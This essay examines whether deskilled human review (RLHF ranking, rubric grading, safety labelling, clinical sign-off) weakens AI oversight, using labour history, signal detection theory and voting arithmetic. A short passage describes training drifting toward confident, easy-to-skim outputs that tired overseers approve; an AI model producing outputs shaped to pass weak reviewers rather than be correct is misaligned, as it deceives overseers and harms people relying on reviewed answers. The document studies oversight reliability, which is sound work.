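# Does deskilling of human reviewers undermine the reliability of AI oversight?

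## How human review enters AI oversight, and the argument about deskilling

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge what the systems produce. These reviewers compare, grade and correct answers, and mark them as safe or harmful. Some are crowd workers who pick up tasks on a website, some work for a contractor, and some are doctors or lawyers. The companies use the judgments to train and test their systems and to stop bad outputs. All of this checking is called oversight.

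Much human review is divided into small, timed tasks with detailed instructions, often at low pay. Critics argue that this deskills the job, meaning roughly that it comes to require less knowledge and allow less judgment. If they are right, the harm extends beyond the reviewers to the developers, hospitals and regulators that rely on their decisions.

### One answer and the people who judge it

In an invented case, someone tells a chatbot that one calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight, and asks whether it can wait a week. The model might give a warm, well-written answer that recommends rest and stretching, or a blunt one that says this could be a blood clot and the person should see a doctor today. The blunt answer is better, but it takes some medical knowledge to be sure of that.

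A reviewer may see both answers while the model is still in training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that reviewers prefer, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks its simplest version into four steps. First, reviewers rank alternative answers. Second, if several people ranked the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, the developer uses the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that can score any answer. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

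Developers commonly build the reward model by assuming that a reviewer prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50 percent. If seven in ten reviewers choose the warm answer about the calf, the best fit scores it about 0.85 higher than the other answer, and training pushes the chatbot towards it. Training may also push the chatbot towards warm reassurance on questions reviewers never saw, since the reward model scores those answers too.

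The formula treats all reviewers as if they judged alike, although they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. The basic version gives a vascular surgeon's choice the same weight as a tired rater's. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the most inconsistent reviewers from RLHF data flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. This shows that the choice of reviewers can change the training signal, but not that the remaining reviewers were right.

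Once a model is trained, its developer may assess it by having a reviewer grade the calf answer against written criteria. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers, works this way. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion states one thing an answer should or shouldn't do and carries a positive or negative number of points, and that the grader records whether the answer met it. For the calf, one criterion might award points for urging same-day care and another might deduct them for advising a wait. The developer can use the total to compare models or versions of one model, or as a reward in further training. The person who writes the criteria need not be the one who applies them, and the writer makes much of the medical judgment.

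A safety reviewer reads the same answer and judges whether it could hurt someone who followed it. Developers use the resulting labels to train classifiers like Llama Guard, Meta's automatic filter for harmful text. Human judgment also goes into safety benchmarks and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), all these uses assume that human judgments, suitably combined, are reliable enough to learn from. The paper cites a review of major RLHF studies, most of which gave no figures for reviewer agreement in their methods sections.

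Suppose a clinic uses the model to draft replies to patients, and a nurse must approve each one before it is sent. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this real-time oversight. Their example is a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-written report on a particular patient. They also describe two kinds of oversight that work over longer periods. In systemic oversight, a designer watches results across many cases and may retrain the system. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. Approving every output is the strongest form of control and the slowest, and at high volume it "degrades into rubber-stamping" (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

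A mistake about the calf does different damage depending on where it happens. If the nurse makes it, one patient is at risk, and there are no other reviewers to outvote the nurse. A mistaken comparison slightly strengthens a preference that the model may then apply in millions of conversations, although other reviewers may outvote it. A mistaken safety label can train a filter to let similar answers through.

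### Judges who know less than the system

These arrangements assume that the reviewer can tell a good answer from a bad one, which gets harder as models improve. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. The term also covers the methods meant to solve this problem. In debate, for example, an AI system argues for and against an answer and a human judge decides. In self-critique, a model points out possible flaws in an output before a human rates it.

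Such methods are hard to test on a model that outperforms everyone, because nobody can check the result. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group then tries to get reliable work out of the model.

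Cotra's example was medical advice. People with no clinical training use the method under test to get sound advice from a model. They can question the model, have it argue with itself or compare its answers for consistency, but they cannot ask a clinician. In the version that Bowman and colleagues describe, they cannot consult the medical literature either. They continue until they are convinced that the model now gives sound advice. Clinicians then compare the result with what careful expert supervision would have achieved. The smaller the remaining gap, the better the method, and *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses this measure. The hope is to find methods that close the gap so reliably that people could trust them where no expert exists to check.

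The first experiment by Bowman and colleagues was a simplified version in which people answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot, and an answer key stood in for the experts. The team needed participants who couldn't do the task alone, so they used specialised exam questions for one set and questions about stories of about 5,000 words for the other. The stories ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but the team allowed five. The story questions were meant to be answerable by any English-fluent, college-educated adult, so it was the time limit that made participants "non-experts" on them.

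That detail bears on the deskilling argument because critics object to short time limits in ordinary review work. The non-experts in sandwiching are also unusual among weak reviewers. By definition, they understand the task, make a good-faith effort and lack only some of the knowledge or skill. In this experiment they could question the chatbot however they liked, and they sent the researchers pages of comments. A method that works for them may not work for reviewers who have the same gaps in knowledge but must follow a fixed script and have a reason to hurry.

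It is unclear how much any of this has changed working practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in production.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that deskilled review undermines AI oversight is really a chain of claims:

1. Oversight depends on reviewers' expertise, discretion and attention.
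2. Companies organise much review work in ways that reduce all three.
3. Reviewers who lack them miss more of the errors that matter.
4. Nothing else in the system makes up for the loss.

Discretion here means a reviewer's authority to interpret instructions, raise problems that the instructions don't list, take more time or refuse to approve. To protect a patient with a possible clot, for example, a nurse must know what a swollen calf might mean and have the authority to do more than correct spelling. Gaube and colleagues argue more generally that an overseer needs the understanding to see that something is wrong, the power to act on it and enough time. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

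But review does not always depend on expertise. Coyne distinguishes three roles a reviewer might play: extending the designers' own views to new cases, providing evidence about some fact, or exercising a kind of delegated authority as a representative of the public. Expertise plainly matters in judging whether the calf answer is medically sound. To learn whether most people would find the answer rude, however, the developer may need a representative sample of people with no special qualification. The deskilling argument therefore applies most strongly to questions whose better and worse answers take some knowledge to tell apart.

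Some direct evidence supports the claim about how companies organise the work. Chaudhuri and Chandhiramowuli followed a data team inside an AI start-up in India and concluded that, as the company codified the team's work more tightly, it came to value the work less and young data workers lost skill. Pay can have a similar effect. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) describes a project that paid outside reviewers per conversation and in-house reviewers by the hour. The researchers thought that paying per conversation encouraged quantity at some risk to quality, though they had not run a controlled comparison. High daily volumes and psychological strain are well documented in content moderation and safety labelling, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) finds little direct evidence about the people who rank answers for RLHF.

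Badly organised review doesn't necessarily let important errors through. Most outputs may be easy enough for even a hurried reviewer to judge well. The argument therefore depends on the extra misses being errors with serious consequences. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, give a reason to expect this: oversight is most critical in rare events and in situations that call for deep familiarity, and long use of automation leaves people least ready for those. Their concern extends to professionals who already had the skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, asks how long a lawyer who only reviews contracts drafted by AI would still notice a missing clause.

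The argument depends most on its final premise, which is also the hardest to establish because it denies that any remedy works well enough. Its defenders do more than point out gaps. They make two arguments, one of which concerns feedback. Developers often evaluate AI systems by users' approval and can also use those approvals in training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would further weaken the next round of review. They present this loop as possible and have not measured it.

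The other argument is that better automated checks give an organisation less incentive to maintain human skill, because they lower its day-to-day value. Gan and Gan (2026) model this mathematically in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. In their numerical illustration, an organisation with the best checker detects 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works and 21.5 percent when it first fails. With the least informative checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75.0 percent. These numbers come from assumptions, not observed workplaces, but they show how automated checks meant to back up human reviewers could weaken the reviewers' skill.

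### The main replies

Some people think the picture of low-paid piecework is out of date. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train AI, told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. It places doctors, lawyers and other experts in part-time work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising that rate for attorneys. If review is moving in this direction, the market may already be restoring the expertise that critics say is missing. But well-paid experts can still have narrow jobs with little discretion. Fortune describes the contractors as grading "micro-tasks" with detailed rubrics.

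Another reply is that combining reviewers' judgments can make up for the weakness of individual reviewers. Suppose each reviewer judges an answer correctly 70 percent of the time and they err independently. A majority of three is then right about 78 percent of the time, and a majority of eleven about 92 percent. But majority voting lowers accuracy when each reviewer is wrong more often than right. If each is right 40 percent of the time, a majority of eleven is right only about 25 percent of the time. The value of combining judgments therefore depends heavily on whether reviewers make scattered mistakes or share a misconception, as they might if most of them judged the warm answer about the calf to be the better one.

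Developers can assist reviewers as well as combine them. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) shows reviewers an AI judge's suggested label and highlights the claims to check. It also makes them pick a label from the full list instead of clicking "approve", to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies, calls designing good assistance "not trivial".

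Researchers in scalable oversight can object to the first premise, because their methods are designed for a judge who knows less than the system. If sandwiching experiments succeed, society might need far fewer experts than the deskilling argument assumes. It is still unclear how much of the other two ingredients such methods need, though a debate, for example, still requires somebody to follow it.

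The most radical reply is that AI will do most of the reviewing. In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 applies criteria that physicians wrote. *Health-SCORE* (2026) cites a validation on 60,896 examples in which the model matched or exceeded the physicians' average agreement in five of seven themes. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) says that AI reviewers may avoid errors caused by fatigue or inattention, but it also raises the worry that they will displace human perspectives. A related view holds that better-aligned models will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and *No Last Mile* (2026) argues that human data work is a permanent feature of economies that use AI.

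Human review is also used to check automated reviewers. *Project Kaleidoscope* uses human labels as the reference set and counts an AI judge towards the final score only if it agrees with them closely enough. People then review far fewer outputs, but a careless label can help a bad judge qualify, and that judge will grade all the other outputs.

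## What deskilling means

Most arguments about deskilling go back to Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), a Marxist history of how managers reorganised work. Braverman compared the reorganised work with craft work, in which the same person planned the job and carried it out. A machinist in the 1870s, given a drawing of a part, decided which tool to use, how deep to cut the metal and how fast to run the lathe. Braverman argued that employers had good reason to end this arrangement, because workers who plan their own work also control its pace and can charge for what they know.

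Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management", is the central figure in this history. Over 26 years from 1880, he ran at least 30,000 metal-cutting tests on twelve variables and condensed the results into a kind of slide rule that gave the best settings for each cut. Machinists then had to follow instructions based on those results, even when their own experience suggested otherwise. Braverman saw three principles in this: managers gather the workers' knowledge and turn it into rules, move the planning into an office, and use that knowledge to specify each task, including the method and the time allowed.

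Braverman called the move of planning from the shop floor into the office the separation of conception from execution. He thought the more familiar phrase, "mental and manual labour", was misleading because managers can split office work in the same way. The theory is therefore easy to apply to AI review, where one person may decide what counts as a good answer and hundreds of others apply that decision.

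Taylor's slide rule presumably gave better settings than many machinists would have chosen. Taylor also argued that management should do such research because no worker had the time or money for thousands of experiments. So a job can lose most of its skill while the product gets better, and anyone who claims that deskilled review is unreliable needs separate evidence that it is.

### The Babbage principle

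Deskilling starts when an employer permanently gives each step of a job to a different person. Dividing a job into steps does not deskill a worker who still does all of them. In Braverman's example, a tinsmith with many funnels to make cuts out all the pieces, then rolls them all, then solders them all. This saves time, and the tinsmith still knows how to make a funnel.

Charles Babbage explained in 1832 why employers would want to do this. Adam Smith had credited the division of labour with making workers more dexterous, saving time lost in switching tasks and encouraging the invention of machines. Babbage added that an employer who divides the work can buy "exactly that precise quantity" of skill each part needs. An employer who gives one person the whole job has to pay for the skill the hardest part requires, even while that person does the easy parts. By Babbage's figures for a pin factory,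 employing craftsmen who could do every step would have more than doubled the labour cost, even if they worked at the same speed.

The same sum works for checking an AI-written summary of a hospital stay. The times and wages here are invented. Suppose a careful check takes half an hour and has three parts:

| Part of the check | Minutes | Cost if a doctor does it ($120 an hour) | Cost with the cheapest suitable reviewer |
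|---|---|---|---|
| Names, dates and doses match the record | 15 | $30 | $5 (clerk, $20 an hour) |
| Each statement has support in the record | 10 | $20 | $6 (nurse, $36 an hour) |
| Nothing important is missing or misleading | 5 | $10 | $10 (doctor, $120 an hour) |
| Whole check | 30 | $60 | $21 |

The cost falls by 65 percent although nobody works any faster. One doctor can now cover six times as many summaries, and defenders of the principle would say that scarce experts should do what only they can do. Braverman knew this defence and thought it mostly false, arguing that employers go on to destroy all-round skill where they find it. The defence still has some merit for a hospital short of doctors.

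The table is based on the assumption that the three parts are separate. A doctor who spends 25 minutes in the record checking doses and statements may happen to notice that a kidney test got worse, and so see that the summary leaves it out, while a doctor who comes in only for the last five minutes may miss it. Braverman specified that the principle applies only to the extent that the work can be divided.

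The hospital could go a step further with Taylor's method. It could ask a panel of doctors to write down what they look for, turn their answers into a checklist and give that to the nurse. The last five minutes would then cost $3 instead of $10, and the whole check would cost $14. The checklist would contain only the knowledge that the doctors thought to write down. This step would save just $7, compared with the $39 already saved, but it would remove the doctor from the check.

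### What studies of work found

Braverman's book started a long argument among sociologists about the "labour process", their term for how employers turn the working time they have bought into actual work. Some objections concern what employers want. *Responsible autonomy* (Abgeller, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) summarises the best known of these, which Andrew Friedman published in 1977. Friedman distinguished direct control, meaning close supervision, from responsible autonomy, in which managers let workers decide how and when to do their tasks and rely on them to share the firm's aims. Employers tended to give autonomy to "central" skilled workers and keep "peripheral" ones under direct control. They gave more autonomy when workers could resist, labour was scarce or demand for the product was high, but they kept overall authority throughout.

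Friedman expected a gradual shift towards responsible autonomy, but Abgeller and colleagues say it did not happen more widely. The distinction is still useful because it suggests that a company might give a few sought-after specialists latitude while holding its crowd workers to a script, and that the specialists could lose that latitude once they were easier to find.

Michael Burawoy objected that Braverman had left out the workers' side. In *Manufacturing Consent*, he drew on ten months as a machine operator in a Chicago factory to ask why workers work as hard as they do. A large part of the answer was a game the operators had built around piece rates, or payments for each completed unit. "Making out" meant beating the quota by enough to earn a bonus. According to the passage quoted in *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026), some operators were content with 125 percent of the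 quota, while others were in a bad mood below 140, which everyone recognised as the ceiling. They did not need close supervision to keep working. A reviewer on piece rates could play the same game with answers graded per hour, but the score would not measure whether the grades were right.

In *Between Marxist Orthodoxy and Critical Theory*, a symposium paper on Braverman's book, Burawoy also identified three assumptions in the theory: that employers see an advantage in separating planning from execution, that they have the power to do it, and that it benefits them. He thought each had failed at times, and that deskilling workers had sometimes harmed employers more than it helped them. An AI developer could be in that position if the cheaper labels made its model worse and the developer could detect this.

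Other critics asked whether work had become less skilled at all. Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, gave theoretical, empirical and methodological arguments against the claim that work was continuing to degrade. A few years earlier, Spenner's *Deciphering Prometheus* had reviewed the measurements and found that studies of whole economies suggested little net change in skill, while case studies of particular trades showed larger changes in both directions. *Upskilling, Deskilling or Polarisation?* found upskilling with some polarisation, and large differences between countries, in European surveys of working conditions from 2005, 2010 and 2015.

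Part of the difficulty is that the skill level of an economy can change because jobs themselves change or because the mix of jobs changes, and a study of one office can show only changes within jobs. Even that evidence can mislead. *The Upgrading and Downgrading of Occupations* (1988) re-examined seemingly strong evidence that clerical work had lost skill and found that it was better explained by a shift in the boundary between neighbouring occupations. If a firm moves the hard part of its clerks' work to people called administrators, the clerks' job looks less skilled although the firm uses as much skill as before.

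Vallas (1990), in *The Concept of Skill*, complained that theorists had grown used to dismissing deskilling even though the findings remained equivocal. Smith, in *Rediscovery of the Labour Process*, describes the replacement of high skills by low ones as "one tendency, among several". That seems a fair reading, so somebody has to study AI review work itself to find out whether content raters have skilled jobs. Neither a general drift towards more skilled work nor Braverman's account of machine shops would settle the question.

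Kenneth Spenner proposed measuring skill directly along two dimensions, and in *Skill* (Spenner 1990) he reported an emerging consensus on them. Substantive complexity is, roughly, how much knowledge and reasoning the work takes. Autonomy-control is how much room the worker has to make decisions, which is close to what discretion means for a reviewer. The two often go together, but not always. *Deskilling a new discourse and some new evidence* used eight waves of an Australian household survey and found broadly parallel trends in autonomy and in a measure of skill intensity, with major discrepancies in some industries and occupations. Smith cites a similar conclusion by Duncan Gallie, that rising skills do not necessarily bring employees more influence at work. A reviewer could therefore do very complex work without having any discretion over it.

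### When automation raises the expertise a job needs

Taylor used tests and instruction cards, but a company can also change a job by automating part of it. The effect on skill then depends on which part is automated. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) built a theory of this effect. They treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks that take different amounts of expertise, and assume that each worker must be able to do every task that isn't automated. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, the remaining tasks take more expertise on average, so fewer people qualify and those who do can earn more. If it takes over the hard tasks, less expert people can enter the occupation and its wages fall.

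Their running example compares two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Stock and inventory clerks lost tasks such as flagging items that had fallen below a support price, and kept the counting, stocking and weighing. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks rose from about 540,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

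The pattern held across 303 occupations. Autor and Thompson measured expertise from the wording of official job descriptions, treating uncommon words that predictably belong to one field as signs of an expert task. They compared the tasks listed in 1977 with those listed in 2018. Occupations that lost expert tasks tended to have lower relative wages and higher employment, while those that lost inexpert tasks tended to have higher relative wages and lower employment. This is good evidence about pay and about who can enter an occupation, but the study did not measure how well anyone did the work.

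In the hospital example, the doctor's job would require more expertise if the AI system wrote up the routine parts of a summary and left the doctor to decide what matters, and less if the system decided what matters and left the doctor to tidy the formatting. MIT Sloan notes in an article on the study that companies could choose to build specialised roles around the expert tasks or use automation to make jobs easier to enter.

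Two of the theory's assumptions fit AI review badly. The first is that the tasks left after automation stay bundled in one job. Autor and Thompson give the example of travel receipts, which professionals file themselves because only the traveller knows what each expense was for. Review work often has no similar reason to keep tasks together, so a company that can send answers to anyone with a web browser can again divide the work among different people, as Babbage described.

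The other is that once a machine does a task, the expertise behind it is "no longer needed anywhere in the economy". Human oversight exists because that is not yet true. Someone who checks a diagnosis drafted by a model still needs to know medicine. In the theory's terms, checking is a new expert task that belongs on the list of what the job requires. An employer who leaves it off will conclude that the job has become easy and hire and pay accordingly, although the errors are as hard to spot as ever.

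### Five things that people call deskilling

Attewell (1990), in *What is skill?*, suggested that some deadlocks in the sociology of work arose because people were using different notions of skill without noticing. Writing on AI has the same problem. Within two sentences, *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, moves from people losing their abilities to untrained people becoming able to do the same work, which pushes down wages. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, define deskilling as the decline of skills a doctor already had, then say that this matches Braverman, who mainly described changes to jobs.

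At least five different things go by the name:

1. A simplified job. The hospital replaces an open-ended check with a ten-item form. The job now needs less knowledge or allows less judgment, whatever the person doing it knows.
2. Skill loss. A doctor who has stopped writing summaries gradually gets worse at seeing what belongs in one.
3. Skill never acquired. A trainee who has only ever read AI-written summaries does not learn to write one. Natali and colleagues call this upskilling inhibition.
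4. Replacement by less trained workers. The hospital gives the doctor's check to a clerk.
5. Skilled work paid as unskilled. The clerk becomes good at finding errors and stays on a clerk's wage.

The first four can all raise the miss rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer accepts as right, but in different ways. Simplifying the job can raise it immediately, because a reviewer who sees an error may have no place on the form to record it. Redesigning the form can undo the damage just as quickly. A form may also help, for instance by prompting a tired doctor to check allergies, so its effect depends on whether it lists the errors that matter.

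Skill loss is slower and harder to reverse. Redesigning a form won't help a doctor who can no longer see the problem. How much skill loss AI causes is disputed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) calls the best-known field evidence, from colonoscopy, a "contested first signal". A failure to acquire skills in the first place is even harder to detect, because no individual gets worse. A hospital would have to compare its trainees with earlier ones, and it might not notice a difference until its experienced staff had retired.

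Replacing trained reviewers with less trained ones matters only where the training is relevant to the task. A clerk may well match a doctor at comparing dates and doses, and may even be more patient, but will probably miss dangerous omissions in a summary more often. The clerk could also raise more false alarms, such as reporting a mismatch because they don't know that two drug names refer to the same medicine.

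Low pay for skilled work is different from deskilling, because a wage does not change what a reviewer knows. If low pay harms accuracy, it does so indirectly. Good reviewers may leave or rush through tasks to earn enough, and managers who think of the work as unskilled may not listen when a reviewer reports a problem. Low pay can be unjust even if it has none of these effects.

### Three reviewers

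Suppose a doctor signs off AI-written summaries all day and almost never changes one. If the software has no way to edit or reject a summary, the hospital has simplified the job, and the doctor still has the knowledge but can't use it. If the doctor can edit and has the time, but has stopped reading closely because the summaries are usually fine, the problem is automation bias. The two cases look identical from the outside. The hospital could check whether the doctor has lost the skill by providing faulty summaries away from the usual software, with plenty of time and an instruction to find what is wrong. A doctor who catches the errors still has the skill. One who misses them may have lost it or never had it, and only an earlier test could show which.

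A doctor whose job has been simplified to clicking could lose skills after years of it, and so suffer both kinds of deskilling. A junior doctor who starts out in this role may never develop those skills.

Suppose a chemist with a PhD grades a model's answers about laboratory procedures on a fixed scoring sheet, which has one line each for the right product, a balanced equation and a sensible reaction temperature. On Spenner's two dimensions, the job can be high in complexity, since judging the temperature may take real knowledge of chemistry, but its autonomy is close to zero. If an answer gets all three right and also recommends storing the waste in a way that could cause a fire, the chemist sees the danger but still gives full marks because the sheet has no line for it.

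The planning has moved from the chemist to whoever wrote the scoring sheet, so the scores are now about as good as that person's foresight. The chemist has forgotten nothing, and the company has not replaced an expert with someone cheaper and may pay this one well. If the sheet's writer is an excellent chemist, the system still has the expertise. But if the sheet is so explicit that a first-year student would fill it in identically, the grader's doctorate adds nothing to the scores, however good it looks in a description of the data.

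Suppose a low-paid rater without medical training has compared many thousands of AI-written summaries of hospital stays with the patients' records. The company lists the job as entry-level and pays by the piece. Over two years the rater has learned that the model often lists medicines that doctors stopped during the stay, and checks for that first. This would count as unskilled work if skill were measured by certificates, even though the rater might perform better than a newly hired doctor at catching this particular error. The rater would probably not do better on rarer errors that take medical knowledge to recognise.

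The rater is doing skilled work for unskilled pay, and for now that skill makes the summaries better. Braverman would expect the company to find out what the rater knows, add a line about stopped medicines to the instructions and hire somebody new to follow it. That could improve how everyone checks stopped medicines, but it would not teach them whatever habit of comparison led the rater to find the pattern. The company would need that habit again when the next version of the model made a different mistake. If the company never finds out what the rater knows, it will lose that knowledge when the rater takes a better job, and its records will show only that one entry-level worker replaced another.

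## What makes review reliable

To learn what it lost when the experienced rater left, the company could give the rater and the replacement the same outputs, some with known errors, and compare their miss rates and false-alarm rates. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that a reviewer marks as wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) calls the two kinds of error undercorrection and overcorrection. A company can estimate both rates with gold items, which are tasks with known answers placed among the ordinary ones. Overall accuracy, the share of all outputs that a reviewer judges correctly, is a more familiar measure but can be badly misleading.

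Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, and 50 of them are wrong. Reviewer A catches 80 percent of the wrong ones and reviewer B catches 30 percent. Both also flag 4 percent of the correct ones.

| | Wrong outputs let through | Right outputs flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 10 | 38 | 95.2% |
| Reviewer B | 35 | 38 | 92.7% |
| Someone who approves everything | 50 | 0 | 95.0% |

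B lets through three and a half times as many errors as A, but their accuracy differs by only 2.5 points because most outputs are right and both reviewers handle those equally well. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading scores higher than B. *Confirmation bias* therefore recommends testing whether an oversight method does better than deferring to the model.

B catches 15 errors and raises 38 false alarms. Leaving B's wages aside, using B is better than having no reviewer if a missed error does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a false alarm. A missed blood clot does far more harm than a second look at a correct answer, but a missed clumsy sentence may not.

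Accuracy also depends on how many outputs are wrong. If half the outputs in a test were wrong, A would score 88 percent and B 63 percent, assuming they worked the same way as when errors are rare. A company that saw only the daily accuracy figures might not think the difference between A and B worth paying for.

### Seeing an error and being ready to flag it

A reviewer can lower their miss rate by flagging more outputs, without getting any better at judging them. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, distinguishes between a reviewer's readiness to flag outputs and their ability to tell right ones from wrong ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using the theory to study how people detect errors and unfairness in AI outputs.

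The theory treats each output as giving the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it looks. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer flags everything above some line. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average right output and the average wrong one, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between those averages. If H is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer flags and F is the false-alarm rate, the formulas that Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use become:

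d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.8) is about 0.84. A's sensitivity is 2.59 and B's is 1.23. B could also catch 80 percent of the errors by flagging outputs on weaker suspicion, but would then flag about 35 percent of the correct outputs, or 333 instead of 38.

Suppose reviewer C sees errors as well as A does but flags an output only when almost certain. If C catches 30 percent of the errors, C will raise about one false alarm in the whole batch. B and C let through the same number of errors for different reasons. Training might help B, but C already has the ability and may be holding back because the company penalises flags that a supervisor later overturns. So a company needs the false-alarm rate to understand the miss rate. Under the deskilling argument, lost expertise should mainly lower sensitivity,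 while rules and penalties that discourage flagging should mainly raise how certain reviewers need to be before they flag an output.

Benk and Miller found such a shift in an experiment with 290 people, who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone and others had help from an AI system that was right 70 percent of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received the system's recommendation needed less evidence before saying the theme was there. Those who knew more about the task were better at distinguishing sets with the theme from sets without it, but their knowledge made no difference to how much evidence they needed. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so this is only weak evidence about doctors or lawyers.

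Beck and colleagues found a similar trade-off in work closer to ordinary review. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants who had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66, so a manager who tracked only accuracy would have thought the requirement improved review. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) similarly warns that when an AI system reviews recommendations, its accuracy can change because it detects errors better or because it has become more suspicious, and that a single score cannot distinguish the two.

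### When several reviewers vote

If each of three independent reviewers catches a share p of some kind of error, a majority catches p³ + 3p²(1 − p) of it. A company could instead hold back an output whenever any one of the three flags it, which catches 1 − (1 − p)³. With A's and B's catch rates, and the same false-alarm rate of 4 percent, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Errors caught if each reviewer catches 80% | Errors caught if each catches 30% | Right outputs flagged, of 950 |
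|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 30% | 38 |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 21.6% | about 4 |
| One flag of three is enough | 99.2% | 65.7% | about 110 |

The majority does worse than a single poor detector because, when each reviewer has a 30 percent chance of seeing an error, exactly one of the three sees it 44 percent of the time, and the other two outvote that person. Whether a majority vote helps reviewers like B catch errors depends on how often they are right about the wrong outputs, not on their accuracy across all outputs, which is nearly 93 percent for B.

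Overall accuracy is again a poor guide. Three reviewers like B, voting by majority, would miss about 39 of the 50 errors, almost four times as many as A. Their accuracy would still be 95.6 percent, higher than A's 95.2, because the vote removes nearly all the false alarms. A company that chose on accuracy would therefore pay for three reviewers instead of A and miss more errors.

The catch rate also has to apply to the kind of error in question. Suppose 40 of the 50 errors are easy and reviewers catch 80 percent of them, while the other ten take expert knowledge and reviewers catch 30 percent. A majority vote of three reviewers raises the expected number of errors caught from 35 to 38 compared with a single reviewer, but lowers the number of hard errors caught from three to about two. If the hard errors are also the dangerous ones, the panel may do more harm than a single reviewer.

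If one flag is enough to send an output to a second stage of review, a reviewer who notices an error can't be outvoted by those who missed it, but someone must then check the flagged outputs. Three reviewers like B would flag about 142 outputs, fewer than a quarter of them wrong. Whoever checks them must know enough to recognise the real errors, or the second stage will approve many of the errors the first stage caught.

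Some evidence from human annotators is consistent with this. *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) compared two ways for a group to mark objects in aerial and satellite images: people either worked independently and the majority decided, or one person did the work and others checked it in turn. The independent groups made 3 percent fewer false detections in one task and 12 percent fewer in the other, but they missed just as much.

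### Errors that reviewers share

These calculations assume that reviewers err independently, so that if one person misses an error, the next is no more likely to miss it. That is doubtful when reviewers follow the same instructions, took the same training and work at the same pace.

Suppose again that each of three reviewers catches 80 percent of a kind of error, but that the instructions fail to cover one such error in six. Nobody catches those, and each reviewer catches 96 percent of the others. A majority now catches 82.9 percent instead of 89.6, and the one-flag rule catches 83.3 percent instead of 99.2. Adding reviewers would not raise the 83.3 percent. Nor would it prevent false alarms when the instructions wrongly forbid something, since all the reviewers will flag it.

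*Odds Law* (2026) proves that some errors in majority voting persist however many voters are added if and only if something the voters share can make the whole group more likely to be wrong than right. If shared circumstances only make everyone less reliable, while each voter remains right more often than not, adding voters still makes the majority more accurate, but more slowly. Extra reviewers could therefore make up for tiredness that cut everyone's catch rate from 80 percent to 60, but not for the gap in the instructions. This seems to me the central mathematical point in favour of the deskilling argument, because a script that removes individual judgment also removes some of the variety that makes voting work.

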